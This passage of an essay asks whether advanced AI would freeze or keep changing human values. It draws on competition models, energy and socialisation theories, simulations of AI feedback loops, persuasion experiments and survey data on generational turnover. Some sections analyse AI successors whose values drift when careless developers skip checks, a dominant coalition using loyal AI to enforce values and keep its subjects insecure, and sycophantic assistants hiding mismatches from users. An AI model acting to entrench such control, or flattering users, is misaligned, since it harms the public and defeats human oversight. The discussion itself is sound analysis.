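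This plan works only if the AI that does the spending still has the values of the AI that did the saving. There may be many upgrades and replacements in between, and each could change those values. Checking that a successor has the right values takes time, and a group that cares less about its successors' values can skip the checks.

Suppose two AI companies start with equal output and repeatedly redesign their systems, and each redesign raises output by 20 per cent. The careful company takes a year over each redesign, including three months checking the new system's values. The careless company skips the checks and takes nine months. After nine years the careful company has finished nine redesigns and the careless one 12, so the careless company produces 73 per cent more. After 36 years it produces nearly nine times as much. By then its systems' values may be very different from those they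 started with, and it has most of the two companies' combined business.

Something like this has happened with countries. Several European powers founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies became very influential. A country that refused to send out settlers for fear of losing their loyalty would have avoided such a break but had less influence on the world. The most powerful societies today also aren't the ones that try hardest to make everyone think alike.

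Competition doesn't reward complete carelessness, though, because a group whose successors are nothing like it hasn't really passed anything on. So competition pushes groups towards some middle level of faithfulness. That level is probably lower where there is new territory or technology to exploit, since speed matters most there and checking is hardest. It is probably higher where everything valuable already has an owner, since a group then has less to gain by taking risks with its successors.

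### How a dominant coalition could answer

Defenders of the lock-in argument can accept most of this but reply that it applies only while there are rivals. A coalition that controlled the world through aligned AI wouldn't have to adopt the values that competition favoured. Even if its own values slowed it down, it could prevent anyone else from overtaking it.

A coalition that gained a dominant position would also have to keep it. Even with 99 per cent of the world's wealth, it would lose its majority in about 460 years if the remaining 1 per cent grew one per cent a year faster. To keep its position for good, it would have to limit its rivals' growth or match it.

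Departments and individual AI systems inside the coalition might also keep competing for computing power and influence, and those best at getting them might not be the most faithful to the founding values. A regime could try to suppress all this rivalry, but it would then have fewer ways to notice when one of its parts had stopped working. The restored original AGI in MacAskill's scheme might solve this problem if the people or systems that consult it still obey it.

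Barnett doubts that AI systems would try to conquer everyone else. He argues that war is costly and wasteful, and that parties that can negotiate usually do better by trading, even when they want entirely different things. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that economists are still confused about why wars happen, and that people would have no way to know whether an AI faction would keep a peace agreement once it had grown stronger. A treaty that both sides' AI systems were built to uphold might provide that assurance. But if the treaty lasted, its terms would be locked in, so even a peaceful world of several powers might not leave values free to change.

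The lock-in side's other reply is that inventions eventually run out. In the example of the two companies, the careless one gains only because there is always another redesign to make. If no improvements were left to find, the three months it saves by skipping the checks would give it no advantage. Competition would then stop favouring groups that let their values change. Values could still change a great deal before that point, and the coalition that locked them in might be descended from one of the careless groups.

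### Values that follow energy

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris gives a different reason to think values would keep changing. His book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) begins in Greece in 1982, when he and some companions met an old farmer riding home on a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When one of the group asked why she wasn't riding, the farmer said she didn't have a donkey.

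Morris thinks the farmer had the values of a farming society and wasn't unusually selfish. In his view, the way people get their energy largely determines which values do well.

Foragers hunt and gather wild food. They mostly live in small groups, move often and own little that anyone could hoard or inherit, so a would-be chief has few ways to make others obey. They tend to disapprove strongly of people who set themselves above the group. Morris thinks they are less bothered by inequality between men and women, and that they accept a fair amount of violence.

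Farmers can feed far more people, but the work is heavy and depends on land that families own and pass on. Large farming societies need someone to organise labour, collect taxes and keep the peace. In Morris's account, their members came to see kings, great differences in wealth and men's authority over women as natural and right.

Fossil fuels changed values again. Farming societies rarely captured more than about 30,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day, counting fuel and animal feed as well as food. The richest industrial societies reached about 230,000 by 2000. Machines made muscle less important, families had fewer children, and industry needed educated workers who could move to where the jobs were. People in these societies generally object to violence, political inequality and inequality between the sexes, but tolerate quite large differences in wealth.

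Societies whose values suit their source of energy grow richer and stronger, and others copy them or lose ground, without anyone having to plan it. So Morris also relies on competition, but in his theory living conditions determine what competition rewards.

The evidence that energy sources shape values is stronger for farming than for fossil fuels. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, and hierarchy followed in many of those places. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and then spread by trade, conquest and imitation, so it's hard to tell how much coal and oil favoured liberal values and how much British and American power spread them. The Soviet Union burned enormous amounts of fossil fuel for decades without becoming a democracy.

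### Values that follow childhood

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used surveys to study much shorter periods. *The Silent Revolution* (1977) argued that people in Western countries were coming to care less about economic and physical security and more about freedom, self-expression and having a say. He called the older priorities materialist and the newer ones postmaterialist.

His best-known question asked people to choose the two most important of four goals for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions and protecting free speech. He classed people who chose order and prices as materialists, those who chose the other two as postmaterialists, and those who chose one from each pair as mixed.

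Inglehart explained the shift with two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people value most what is in short supply, so those who have always had enough to eat tend to want other things. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions in which they grew up. A woman who was hungry as a child in the 1930s may still put security first in the 1960s, even though she now has a good job and plenty to eat. Her daughter, who has never been hungry, may care more about free speech.

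If the scarcity hypothesis were the whole explanation, values would follow the economy up and down within a few years. Inglehart did find some short-term changes like this, with people of all ages becoming more materialist when inflation rose. But under the socialisation hypothesis, much of the effect of prosperity appears only decades later, when people raised in prosperity have become adults and older people raised in hardship have begun to die.

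Inglehart's mechanism depends on new generations. Surveys suggest that much, though not all, of the shift he described came from younger cohorts replacing older ones. If AI ended ageing and few people had children, a richer world would still affect everyone's immediate worries, but few children would have their values shaped by growing up in it.

### What an AI economy might do to values

Both theories imply that if AI transforms the economy, values will change too, but they don't agree on the direction.

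Morris's reasoning could imply less equality. Industrial states needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they had practical reasons to educate them and keep them content. If AI did all that work, those reasons would weaken, and societies that stopped treating people as political equals might face no disadvantage. This extends Morris's theory beyond the three cases it was built on, and those cases can't show which values would suit an economy that barely needs human labour.

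In Inglehart's theory, values depend most on whether ordinary people feel secure. If AI made everyone rich, children would grow up taking comfort for granted, and postmaterialist values should spread further. But in the final chapter of *Cultural Evolution* (2018), Inglehart worried about what he called artificial intelligence society, in which automation threatens even well-educated people's jobs and most of the gains go to a small group at the top. He argued that people who feel insecure become more willing to support strong leaders and less tolerant of outsiders.

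Hanson also expects wealth to change values, but for a different reason than Morris. Morris thinks liberal values spread because they work well in industrial societies. Hanson thinks people go back to many of these values when life is easy and selection is weak, and he worries that they work badly. If AI made people much richer while leaving them in charge, Hanson's account suggests that their habits would become still more forager-like.

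Defenders of the lock-in argument can reply that living conditions change values only through people who grow up under them, or through rivals who punish a society for having the wrong values. A dominant coalition could have no rivals and could rely on AI instead of people to enforce its values. An AI built to enforce a constitution would have no formative years of the kind Inglehart describes, and growing wealth would not necessarily weaken its commitment to the constitution. The public could become more postmaterialist and still have no influence over the AI systems that ran the police.

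North Korea shows on a small scale that a government can keep values that badly damage its economy. South Korea has been far richer for decades, yet the Kim family has stayed in power without copying it. The regime depends on closed borders, harsh repression, Chinese support and, more recently, nuclear weapons. A world government with loyal AI wouldn't need a foreign protector, and its subjects would have no richer neighbour to envy.

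A coalition could also control the conditions in which people grow up. If insecure childhoods make people more willing to accept authority, a regime that understood this could keep its subjects insecure, however much wealth its machines produced. And if technology stops advancing, those conditions might stop changing even if no one controls them. Each generation would then grow up in much the same world as the one before, and Morris's and Inglehart's theories would give little reason to expect its values to differ.

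## The case that AI slows change through the people who use it

In the arguments so far, values stay the same either because someone controls them or because conditions stop changing. Qiu and colleagues propose that values might also stagnate without either cause, if people keep getting their own views back from AI models.

Suppose a man is fairly sure that grown children should take in their ageing parents, and he asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot has learned from millions of people, most of whom think as he does, so it agrees with him and he comes away surer. He treats its answer as a second opinion, although it is partly drawn from his own opinion and others like it. The next model's training data will then include his more confident view.

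### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop, in which N agents, one AI model and N − 1 people, try to estimate a fixed number. At each step everyone takes their own noisy measurement. The people tell the AI, but never one another, what they believe and how sure they are. The AI then combines their reports and broadcasts the result.

A table called the trust matrix lists how much weight each agent gives to every other agent's belief. An entry of 0 means the agent ignores the other, and 1 means it trusts the other's belief as much as its own. An entry of 0.1 means it treats the other as only a tenth as sure as the other claims to be. Here the only entries above zero are λ₁, the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂, each person's trust in the AI.

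Everyone combines evidence by the standard rules of probability but mistakenly treats what the AI tells them as independent evidence. Part of it is what they told the AI earlier, so they count that part again and become more confident. They report their higher confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everybody else.

The damage depends on how much of a person's confidence comes back to them through the AI. Suppose N is 101 and both trust levels, λ₁ and λ₂, are 0.1. The AI adds up the confidence of 100 people at a tenth of its stated strength, which gives ten times one person's confidence. Each person then counts a tenth of that, so a round trip returns exactly as much confidence as went in. In general, a round trip multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which here is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

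The threshold is a factor of 1. If both trust levels were 0.09, the factor would be 0.81, and 12 per cent of the original confidence would remain after ten round trips. If both were 0.11, the factor would be 1.21, and the same evidence would come back almost seven times as strong. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors soon carry too much weight for later measurements to correct. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is then certain to settle on a wrong answer, and that at or below the threshold everyone eventually reaches the right one. With trust levels of exactly 0.1, the group therefore just avoids lock-in, though in their simulations of the threshold case it became overconfident along the way.

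With a million users, both trust levels need only be slightly above 0.001 to cross the threshold, provided the AI keeps adding up people's confidence as their number grows. If it instead averaged their reports, so that a million people counted for no more than one, λ₁ would be one in a million and the factor would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. They also say that fact-checking, and abilities that AI gains without learning from people, could break the loop.

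The theorem is about beliefs about a fixed fact that everyone keeps measuring. People don't agree that there is any such fact about values, let alone how to measure it, so it's unclear what settling on a wrong answer would mean. The growth in confidence may still carry over, because someone who keeps hearing their own opinion back will be harder to persuade, whether or not that opinion can be true or false.

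### A simulated debate and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an "authority" that could see the group's opinions. In each round the agents consulted the authority and then updated their own opinions. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring when she was ill. Opinions on this started in two camps, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9. On all four topics the agents ended up close together near one end of the scale.

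The simulation's set-up made agreement likely. The agents could learn only from the authority, and they were instructed to state a belief in under ten words, take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence of how often people would agree in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a year-long record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one website. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch, and measured how far apart users' concepts were. Their diversity score is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if none are related. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

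If chatbots narrow people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of these moral and political concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues counted concepts of every kind, diversity fell among both groups.

They also looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. On another measure, of how evenly concepts are spread across topics, it bent upwards at the last GPT-3.5 switch, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

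The mix of users might have changed after each switch, so Qiu and colleagues also followed the heaviest one per cent of users. Among these users, each further switch was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The effects were small. On the main measure and the two significant ones, diversity fell with each switch by between an eighth and a seventh of the standard deviation that remained within users after the controls. Among light users, diversity tended to rise with use, perhaps because newcomers were still discovering what a chatbot could do, or because people who found it unhelpful gave up.

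Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor guide to their values, since someone who stops asking about abortion may still hold the same view of it.

### An assistant that remembers old values

The true answer in Qiu's model never changes, so the model can't show whether people would keep up with a changing world. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, address this directly. All three work at Google DeepMind. In their model everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values from the past. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the environment, meaning the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. For one person and one assistant, the equations are:

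dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

dE/dt = v

Experience pulls the person's values towards the environment at a rate w, while the assistant pulls them back towards its own picture of the person at a rate α. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ, which is unrelated to Qiu's trust levels. The environment moves at a steady speed v.

The environment, the person and the assistant's picture of the person eventually move at the same speed, with constant gaps between them. With the paper's standard settings of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, but a strong influence of α = 0.5, the assistant's picture trails the person by v/λ, or 0.02. It therefore pulls the person back by half of that, 0.01, at every step. For the person to still advance by 0.002 a step, experience has to pull them forward by 0.012. At w = 0.05, that requires a gap of 0.24 between the person and the environment.

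The general formula for this lag is (α + λ)v/(λw). It gives 0.04 with no AI influence, 0.08 at α = 0.1 and 0.24 at α = 0.5, which puts people 20, 40 and 120 steps behind the environment. The lag grows if people also learn about the world through their assistants. If half of what they learned came that way, the lag at α = 0.1 would rise from 0.08 to 0.18.

But a steady lag doesn't lock values in. People who are always 120 steps behind still change as fast as the environment does, and they eventually reach every position it has passed through, though they may be worse off for being late.

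The paper's stronger evidence for lock-in comes from how people recover after a shock. Tomašev and colleagues changed the environment suddenly, as a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis might, and timed how long people took to regain 90 per cent of their earlier well-being. The more influence the assistants had, the longer recovery took. It was slowest when the assistants had strong influence (α above 0.25) and learned slowly (λ below 0.1). In a separate run of 150 steps, with an extreme change at step 30, people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed badly mismatched with the environment but kept using their assistants heavily.

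People in the model kept using their assistants because they gave up on one only when it no longer matched them. If a person and an assistant are out of date in the same way, they still match, so the person keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and note that a sycophantic assistant would make it harder to escape by hiding any mismatches that did arise.

But they also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away. Under the equations above, one person at the standard settings takes about 46 steps to close nine-tenths of the gap with no AI influence, 98 at α = 0.1 and 287 at α = 0.5. In the 150-step run, people had only 120 steps to recover, after which someone with α = 0.5 would still have more than a third of the gap left to close. A population that looks trapped may therefore just be recovering slowly. That could still matter a great deal if the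 next shock arrived before people had recovered from the last.

Change in values does slow down in two extensions of the model. In one, institutions partly follow public opinion, so when assistants slow changes in people's values, institutions change more slowly too. If institutions adjust to opinion at the same rate as people learn from experience, values change at a fraction of the speed that outside forces alone would produce. That fraction is a half at α = 0, a third at α = 0.1 and a seventh at α = 0.5.

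In the other extension, the developer pulls every assistant towards one fixed set of values, such as a written constitution. Suppose two groups would otherwise settle at +1 and −1, α is 0.1, and the assistants follow the constitution as closely as they follow their users. Even if the groups never meet, they end up at +0.5 and −0.5. If the environment kept moving while the constitution stayed the same, the equations imply that values would move at only half the environment's speed, and the gap between the two would grow without limit. Developers do revise their constitutions, so much would depend on how often they did so and on how many companies supply the models.

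### Faster learning can help or hurt

In Tomašev's model, an assistant that learns faster does less harm. Raising its learning rate, λ, from 0.1 to 0.5 at α = 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.08. An assistant that weakened its pull whenever its user fell behind would also help.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. In its model, everyone starts with one private clue about an unknown fact, then listens to their neighbours and to a single AI system trained on what the population currently believes. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably brings people closer to the truth across a range of plausible societies, but some weightings do if it updates slowly enough.

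In Tomašev's model, each AI assistant follows one person, who keeps learning from the world, so a more recent picture of that person is better. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people learn nothing new from the world after the start, so frequent retraining mostly feeds a group's existing slant back to it. The majority's slant is usually the strongest because its members already hear so much from one another. Acemoglu and colleagues find that separate systems trained on particular communities or topics avoid this problem, whereas replacing them with one global system leaves people worse informed about at least one thing. People in this model would eventually agree even without AI, so AI mainly affects whose opinions shape the agreement.

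All three models keep the same people forever. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this makes their model reasonable only within a generation. A young person's assistant would have little history to pull them back to, so new generations might undo much of the lag. The models also simply assume how much AI influences people.

### Whether AI changes people's minds

Experiments show that AI can shift opinions, at least for a short time. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others used an AI autocomplete that the researchers had set to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none of them,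 ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those with AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

An experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found this kind of shift with GPT-3. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because a suggestion that arrives while someone is still forming a thought affects which ideas they pursue next, but that study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect.

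Warnings may not help much. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete study, told Scientific American that they had warned people before and after the task, and "nothing helped". Warnings seem to help more when the AI argues openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants who read a general warning beforehand had some protection against a chatbot that tried to change their minds.

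*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these shifts fade by questioning people again after about two weeks. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one example, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts that a person had rated harshly, and for a stricter view of acts they had rated mildly. Harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later. Mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people had given any. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot didn't change.

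The sample was small and young. Extreme ratings also tend to drift back towards the middle on their own, although Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out as the cause. If the result holds up, a short conversation can move moral judgements for at least two weeks. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average. The effect was still there after two months.

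In these experiments, the AI pushed people towards a position that someone else had chosen, and they moved towards it. This doesn't show that AI makes values stagnate. If AI routinely did this to its users, values might change faster than before. The stagnation argument requires an AI that mostly repeats people's existing views back to them.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared the two cases directly, with 83 participants. Among those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 per cent changed their opinion. Even among those whose chatbot reinforced their view, 33 per cent did, as did 31 per cent of those with a balanced chatbot. With so few people, the difference between the disagreeing and reinforcing chatbots wasn't statistically significant.

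*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a much stronger effect of agreement. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33 per cent of trials when the AI disagreed and on 0.3 per cent when it agreed. People have little reason to reconsider a quick judgement about faces when someone else has just confirmed it. They may be more willing to reconsider a moral view, because they will have other occasions to think about it and other people to discuss it with.

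### More alike, but not necessarily stuck

People who use AI may also come to write and think more like one another. A literature review, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, describes an experiment in which AI help improved people's creative writing, especially among less creative writers, but made their work more alike. *The convergence paradox* warns against confusing individual texts with the whole set, which can become less varied even as each text becomes more creative.

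AI's wording is already common in some kinds of writing. *Who Accommodates Whom?* quotes an estimate that up to 17.5 per cent of computer science abstracts showed signs of AI editing by early 2024. People may also accept AI's wording of their political opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political issues, and AI models turned those opinions into paragraphs. When asked to edit each paragraph until it expressed what they thought, participants made changes only 23 per cent of the time, and most of those changes were minor.

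This matters for the loop because developers may later train new models on such paragraphs as if people had written them unaided. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the answers of various AI models. Training on AI-written opinions could therefore make the next models represent people as even less varied. The people themselves may not have changed, since someone can accept a bland paragraph without adopting the opinion in it.

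Even if people's values became more alike, they could keep changing. When a population takes its opinions from one source, those opinions can all change at once if the source changes. Hanson thinks values have drifted more since the world's cultures began to merge.

The largest experiment found evidence against narrowing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website over 38 days in late 2024. Some saw ordinary search results, and others also saw an AI-written answer citing up to five articles. With AI answers, the average reader's attention was spread over the equivalent of 5.6 equally read topics, compared with 4.6 without them. The ten most popular topics took 36.7 per cent of a reader's attention, compared with 40.7 per cent. Readers with AI answers also took in 69 per cent more information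 on the most widely read topics, so they had more in common.

Most of this came from the AI answers themselves. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, each reader's attention was spread no more widely than without AI. The experiment measured what people saw, not what they valued, and every answer drew on a single newspaper's archive.

It does show that AI can bring people information they would not otherwise have come across, which in Tomašev's model would strengthen the environment's pull relative to the assistant's. But 38 days is a short time for values to change, and the two-month follow-up on conspiracy theories isn't much longer. The loop also depends on a developer retraining a model on what its users have come to think, and none of these experiments ran long enough for that to happen.

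## How much value change came from deaths and new generations

Suppose 2 per cent of a country's adults die each year and the same number of young people come of age. Divorce is approved of by 30 per cent of those who die and 80 per cent of those who come of age. Approval then rises by 2 per cent of that 50-point gap, or one point a year, even if nobody changes their mind. If people lived longer and turnover halved, approval would rise by only half a point a year.

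A gap like this closes unless the young keep changing. If every new generation approves at 80 per cent, the people dying will eventually approve at 80 per cent too, and the average will stop moving. So deaths mostly spread a change that has already happened among the young. Something else has to cause that change, such as the prosperous childhoods in Inglehart's theory.

Ending death would also slow value change rather than stop it if people kept having children. Suppose half of all adults approve of something at the start. After 50 years of ordinary turnover, the original adults would all be dead and approval would be 80 per cent, the rate among the people who replaced them. If nobody died but just as many young people came of age each year, the population would double in those 50 years. The original adults would make up half of it, and approval would be 65 per cent. Approval would stay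 at 50 per cent only if births stopped too.

Whether deaths kept values changing in the past therefore depends on how much the generations' values differed and how much people changed their minds during their lives.

### Telling turnover from changed minds

The General Social Survey has asked new samples of American adults many of the same questions since 1972. It interviews most people only once, so researchers usually track groups born in the same years rather than individuals. If 40 per cent of people born in the 1940s approved of something in 1980 and 55 per cent did in 2010, some of them presumably changed their minds.

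The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised a way to turn such comparisons into shares of the total change. A researcher estimates how much approval rises with each later year of birth among people surveyed at the same time, and how much it rises with each passing year among people born in the same year. Suppose the first and last surveys are 45 years apart, and the average adult in the last was born 43 years after the average adult in the first. If approval is 0.4 points higher for each later year of birth, turnover accounts for about 17 points of the rise. If approval also rises by 0.6 points a year among people born in the same year, changed minds account for another 27 points.

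Those invented figures are close to the real ones for American views of gay relationships. The share of adults who considered sex between two people of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, attribute 27.2 points of the rise (58 per cent) to people changing their minds and 17.4 points (37 per cent) to generational turnover. The two parts add up to slightly less than the total because the method fits straight lines to a trend that curved.

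The split is less precise than its decimal places imply. If people become less tolerant as they age, older generations will look less tolerant partly because they are old, and the method can't separate this from the effect of when they were born. A generation's average can also shift without anyone changing their mind, for example if immigrants join it or if its less tolerant members die sooner.

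The estimate for turnover also reflects much more than the effect of growing up in a different time. It fell by 46 per cent when Kranjac and Wagmiller allowed for changes in the population's education, churchgoing, political views, ethnic make-up, family structure and region.

### What would have happened without turnover

If nobody had died or come of age after 1973, and the same people had changed their minds to the same extent, acceptance of gay relationships would have reached about 39 per cent in 2018. Actual acceptance passed that level around 2008, so by this rough estimate, acceptance would have been about ten years behind without deaths and new generations.

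The delay might have been longer, because turnover may have helped to change minds. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) used repeated interviews with the same Americans between 2008 and 2016 to examine whether the shift could be traced to falling religiosity or to more people knowing someone openly gay.

 If young gay people came out in greater numbers than their elders had, their arrival would have altered what their parents and colleagues thought.

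Living people's views can also move backwards. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that between 1973 and 1991, turnover added 4.8 points to acceptance while changed minds took away 4.6. From 1991 to 2002, changed minds added 9.6 points and turnover added 4.9. From 2002 to 2018, changed minds added 21.0 and turnover added 8.2. Similarly, between 1972 and 1988, turnover pushed American views on gender roles steadily away from tradition, while the effect of changed minds varied erratically from one survey to the next.

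Support for same-sex marriage grew even faster. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, reports that support for a legal right to it rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016. Baunach (2011), in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, attributes about two-thirds of the change between 1988 and 2006 to people changing their minds and a third to turnover, as younger generations replaced older ones. Turnover alone could hardly have produced the whole rise by 2016, since many of the adults of 1988 were still alive.

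### Most values move more slowly

Gay rights are unusual, though, and a fair test of the claim about death needs a wider range of values. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) compared 283 measures of opinion and behaviour from the General Social Survey. On 195 of them, or 69 per cent, differences between generations were larger than changes within generations.

Americans' views of sex before marriage changed almost entirely because older generations died and younger ones replaced them. In the early 1970s, 62 per cent of those born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51 per cent of those born around 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Neither group's views changed much afterwards. By contrast, much of the rise in support for legalising marijuana, from 17 per cent in 1987 to 67 per cent in 2018, must have come from people changing their minds, because in any given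 year support varied little with birth year among people born after the 1950s.

Generational turnover can stop changing average views, as with the belief that men should earn the money while women look after the home. Each generation born up to 1966 rejected this belief more firmly than the one before, but people born over the following 30 years hold much the same views on it as one another. Once the older generations have died, further deaths will barely change the average.

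Hout measured how well people's year of birth and the year of the survey accounted for differences in their answers, so his 69 per cent isn't the share of the change that turnover caused. Adults in a single survey may have been born 70 years apart, while the surveys span only 46 years, so birth year can account for more of the differences even when both contribute equally to the trend. Differences by birth year also partly reflect age. The largest change on Hout's list is in being retired, mostly because people born in 1920 were older when interviewed than people born in 1980.

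The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, an earlier report on the same survey, Hout (2020) concluded that Americans came to accept sexual minorities mainly through cohort replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute more of the change to people changing their minds. Their method is better for judging the effect of death because it estimates how many points of a trend each process produced.

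Values that people find hard to discuss seem to change more through generational turnover. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) studied answers to 56 questions asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, on topics from euthanasia to whether children should be imaginative. Assuming that no generation ever changed its views reduced explanatory power less for the more sensitive topics. People may treat such beliefs as central to who they are, or they may rarely hear other views that would prompt them to reconsider. The pattern has at least one large exception, since views of homosexuality, also a sensitive topic, changed a great deal within generations.

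Most of these surveys cover particular issues. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) looked at broader personal values. It followed people aged 25 to 70 from 2008 to 2019 and found few differences between cohorts, so generational turnover probably didn't change those values much.

### Whether adults change their minds for good

A better way to find out whether people change is to question the same people again, in what is called a panel study. But people often give different answers without having changed their minds. They may misread a question or be influenced by something they saw on the news that morning.

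Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two explanations of people's survey answers. In the settled-dispositions model, people form a view early in life and return to it after departing from it temporarily. In the active-updating model, people change their view after a new experience and keep the new view until something else changes it.

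Suppose a survey asks a woman three times, at two-year intervals, how far she agrees that a working mother can be as close to her children as one who stays at home. On a scale from 0 to 10, she answers 4, then 7. Her third answer will probably be near 7 if she has updated her view, but nearer her usual level if her view is settled and the 7 was temporary. Across many people, the second answer is a better predictor of the third than the first is if people update their views, while the first two are equally good predictors if views are settled.

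Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a refined version of this test to 183 questions from three General Social Survey panels run between 2006 and 2014, which gave them 536 sets of answers. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three panels for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. Views on gender, civil liberties and trust in other people were among the most settled.

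The test could favour updating even if few people changed, so the result is strong evidence that most of the movement in people's answers is temporary. But the panels lasted only about four years, and moral views can change over much longer periods. Even after 2002, when opinion on gay relationships was moving unusually fast, people changing their minds added only about five points every four years. If people changing their minds shifted opinion on another issue by 20 points over a century, the net change over four years would be less than one person in a hundred, and a panel would probably miss it.

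Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels. It analysed 428 measures from six studies in five countries, and some of the studies had followed people for decades. A model in which each person moves steadily in their own direction fitted 297 of the measures best, while the settled model fitted 112 best. Adults do change permanently, but slowly, by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. By comparison, Hout found that views of gay sex within American generations moved one standard deviation between 1990 and 2018, about five times as fast.

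In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out that counting which model fits better shows little about how much people change. They took 609 measures from seven panels, set aside temporary fluctuations, and estimated how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the study rather than from lasting differences between them. Change accounted for a median of 9.4 per cent, and never more than 26 per cent. Its share was highest for measures such as life satisfaction and confidence in particular politicians, and close to zero for abortion and civil liberties. When they dropped each person's last interview, the share usually fell, which suggests that short panels understate change.

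Edelmann and colleagues infer that turnover probably drives most change in a society's culture. That is plausible, but their measure can't establish it. If every adult in a country moved half a standard deviation in the same direction over ten years, an even split of opinion would become 69 per cent against 31. Yet on their measure this shift would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation, because people would still differ from one another far more than they had moved. If instead half the population moved one way and half moved equally far the other way, the measure would show plenty of personal change even though the average stayed the same.

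The panels and the repeated surveys are therefore compatible. Most adults keep most of their values, so slow change depends heavily on generational turnover. But when something moves living people in the same direction, they can change a society faster than turnover could. If AI ended ageing, it would remove turnover but not this faster kind of change, unless it also made people harder to persuade.

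### The deaths of leading scientists

Those surveys count every death equally, although some people have far more influence than others. Planck thought science progresses as the young replace the old, an idea MacAskill extends to morals. Leading scientists are a natural group in which to test Planck's idea.

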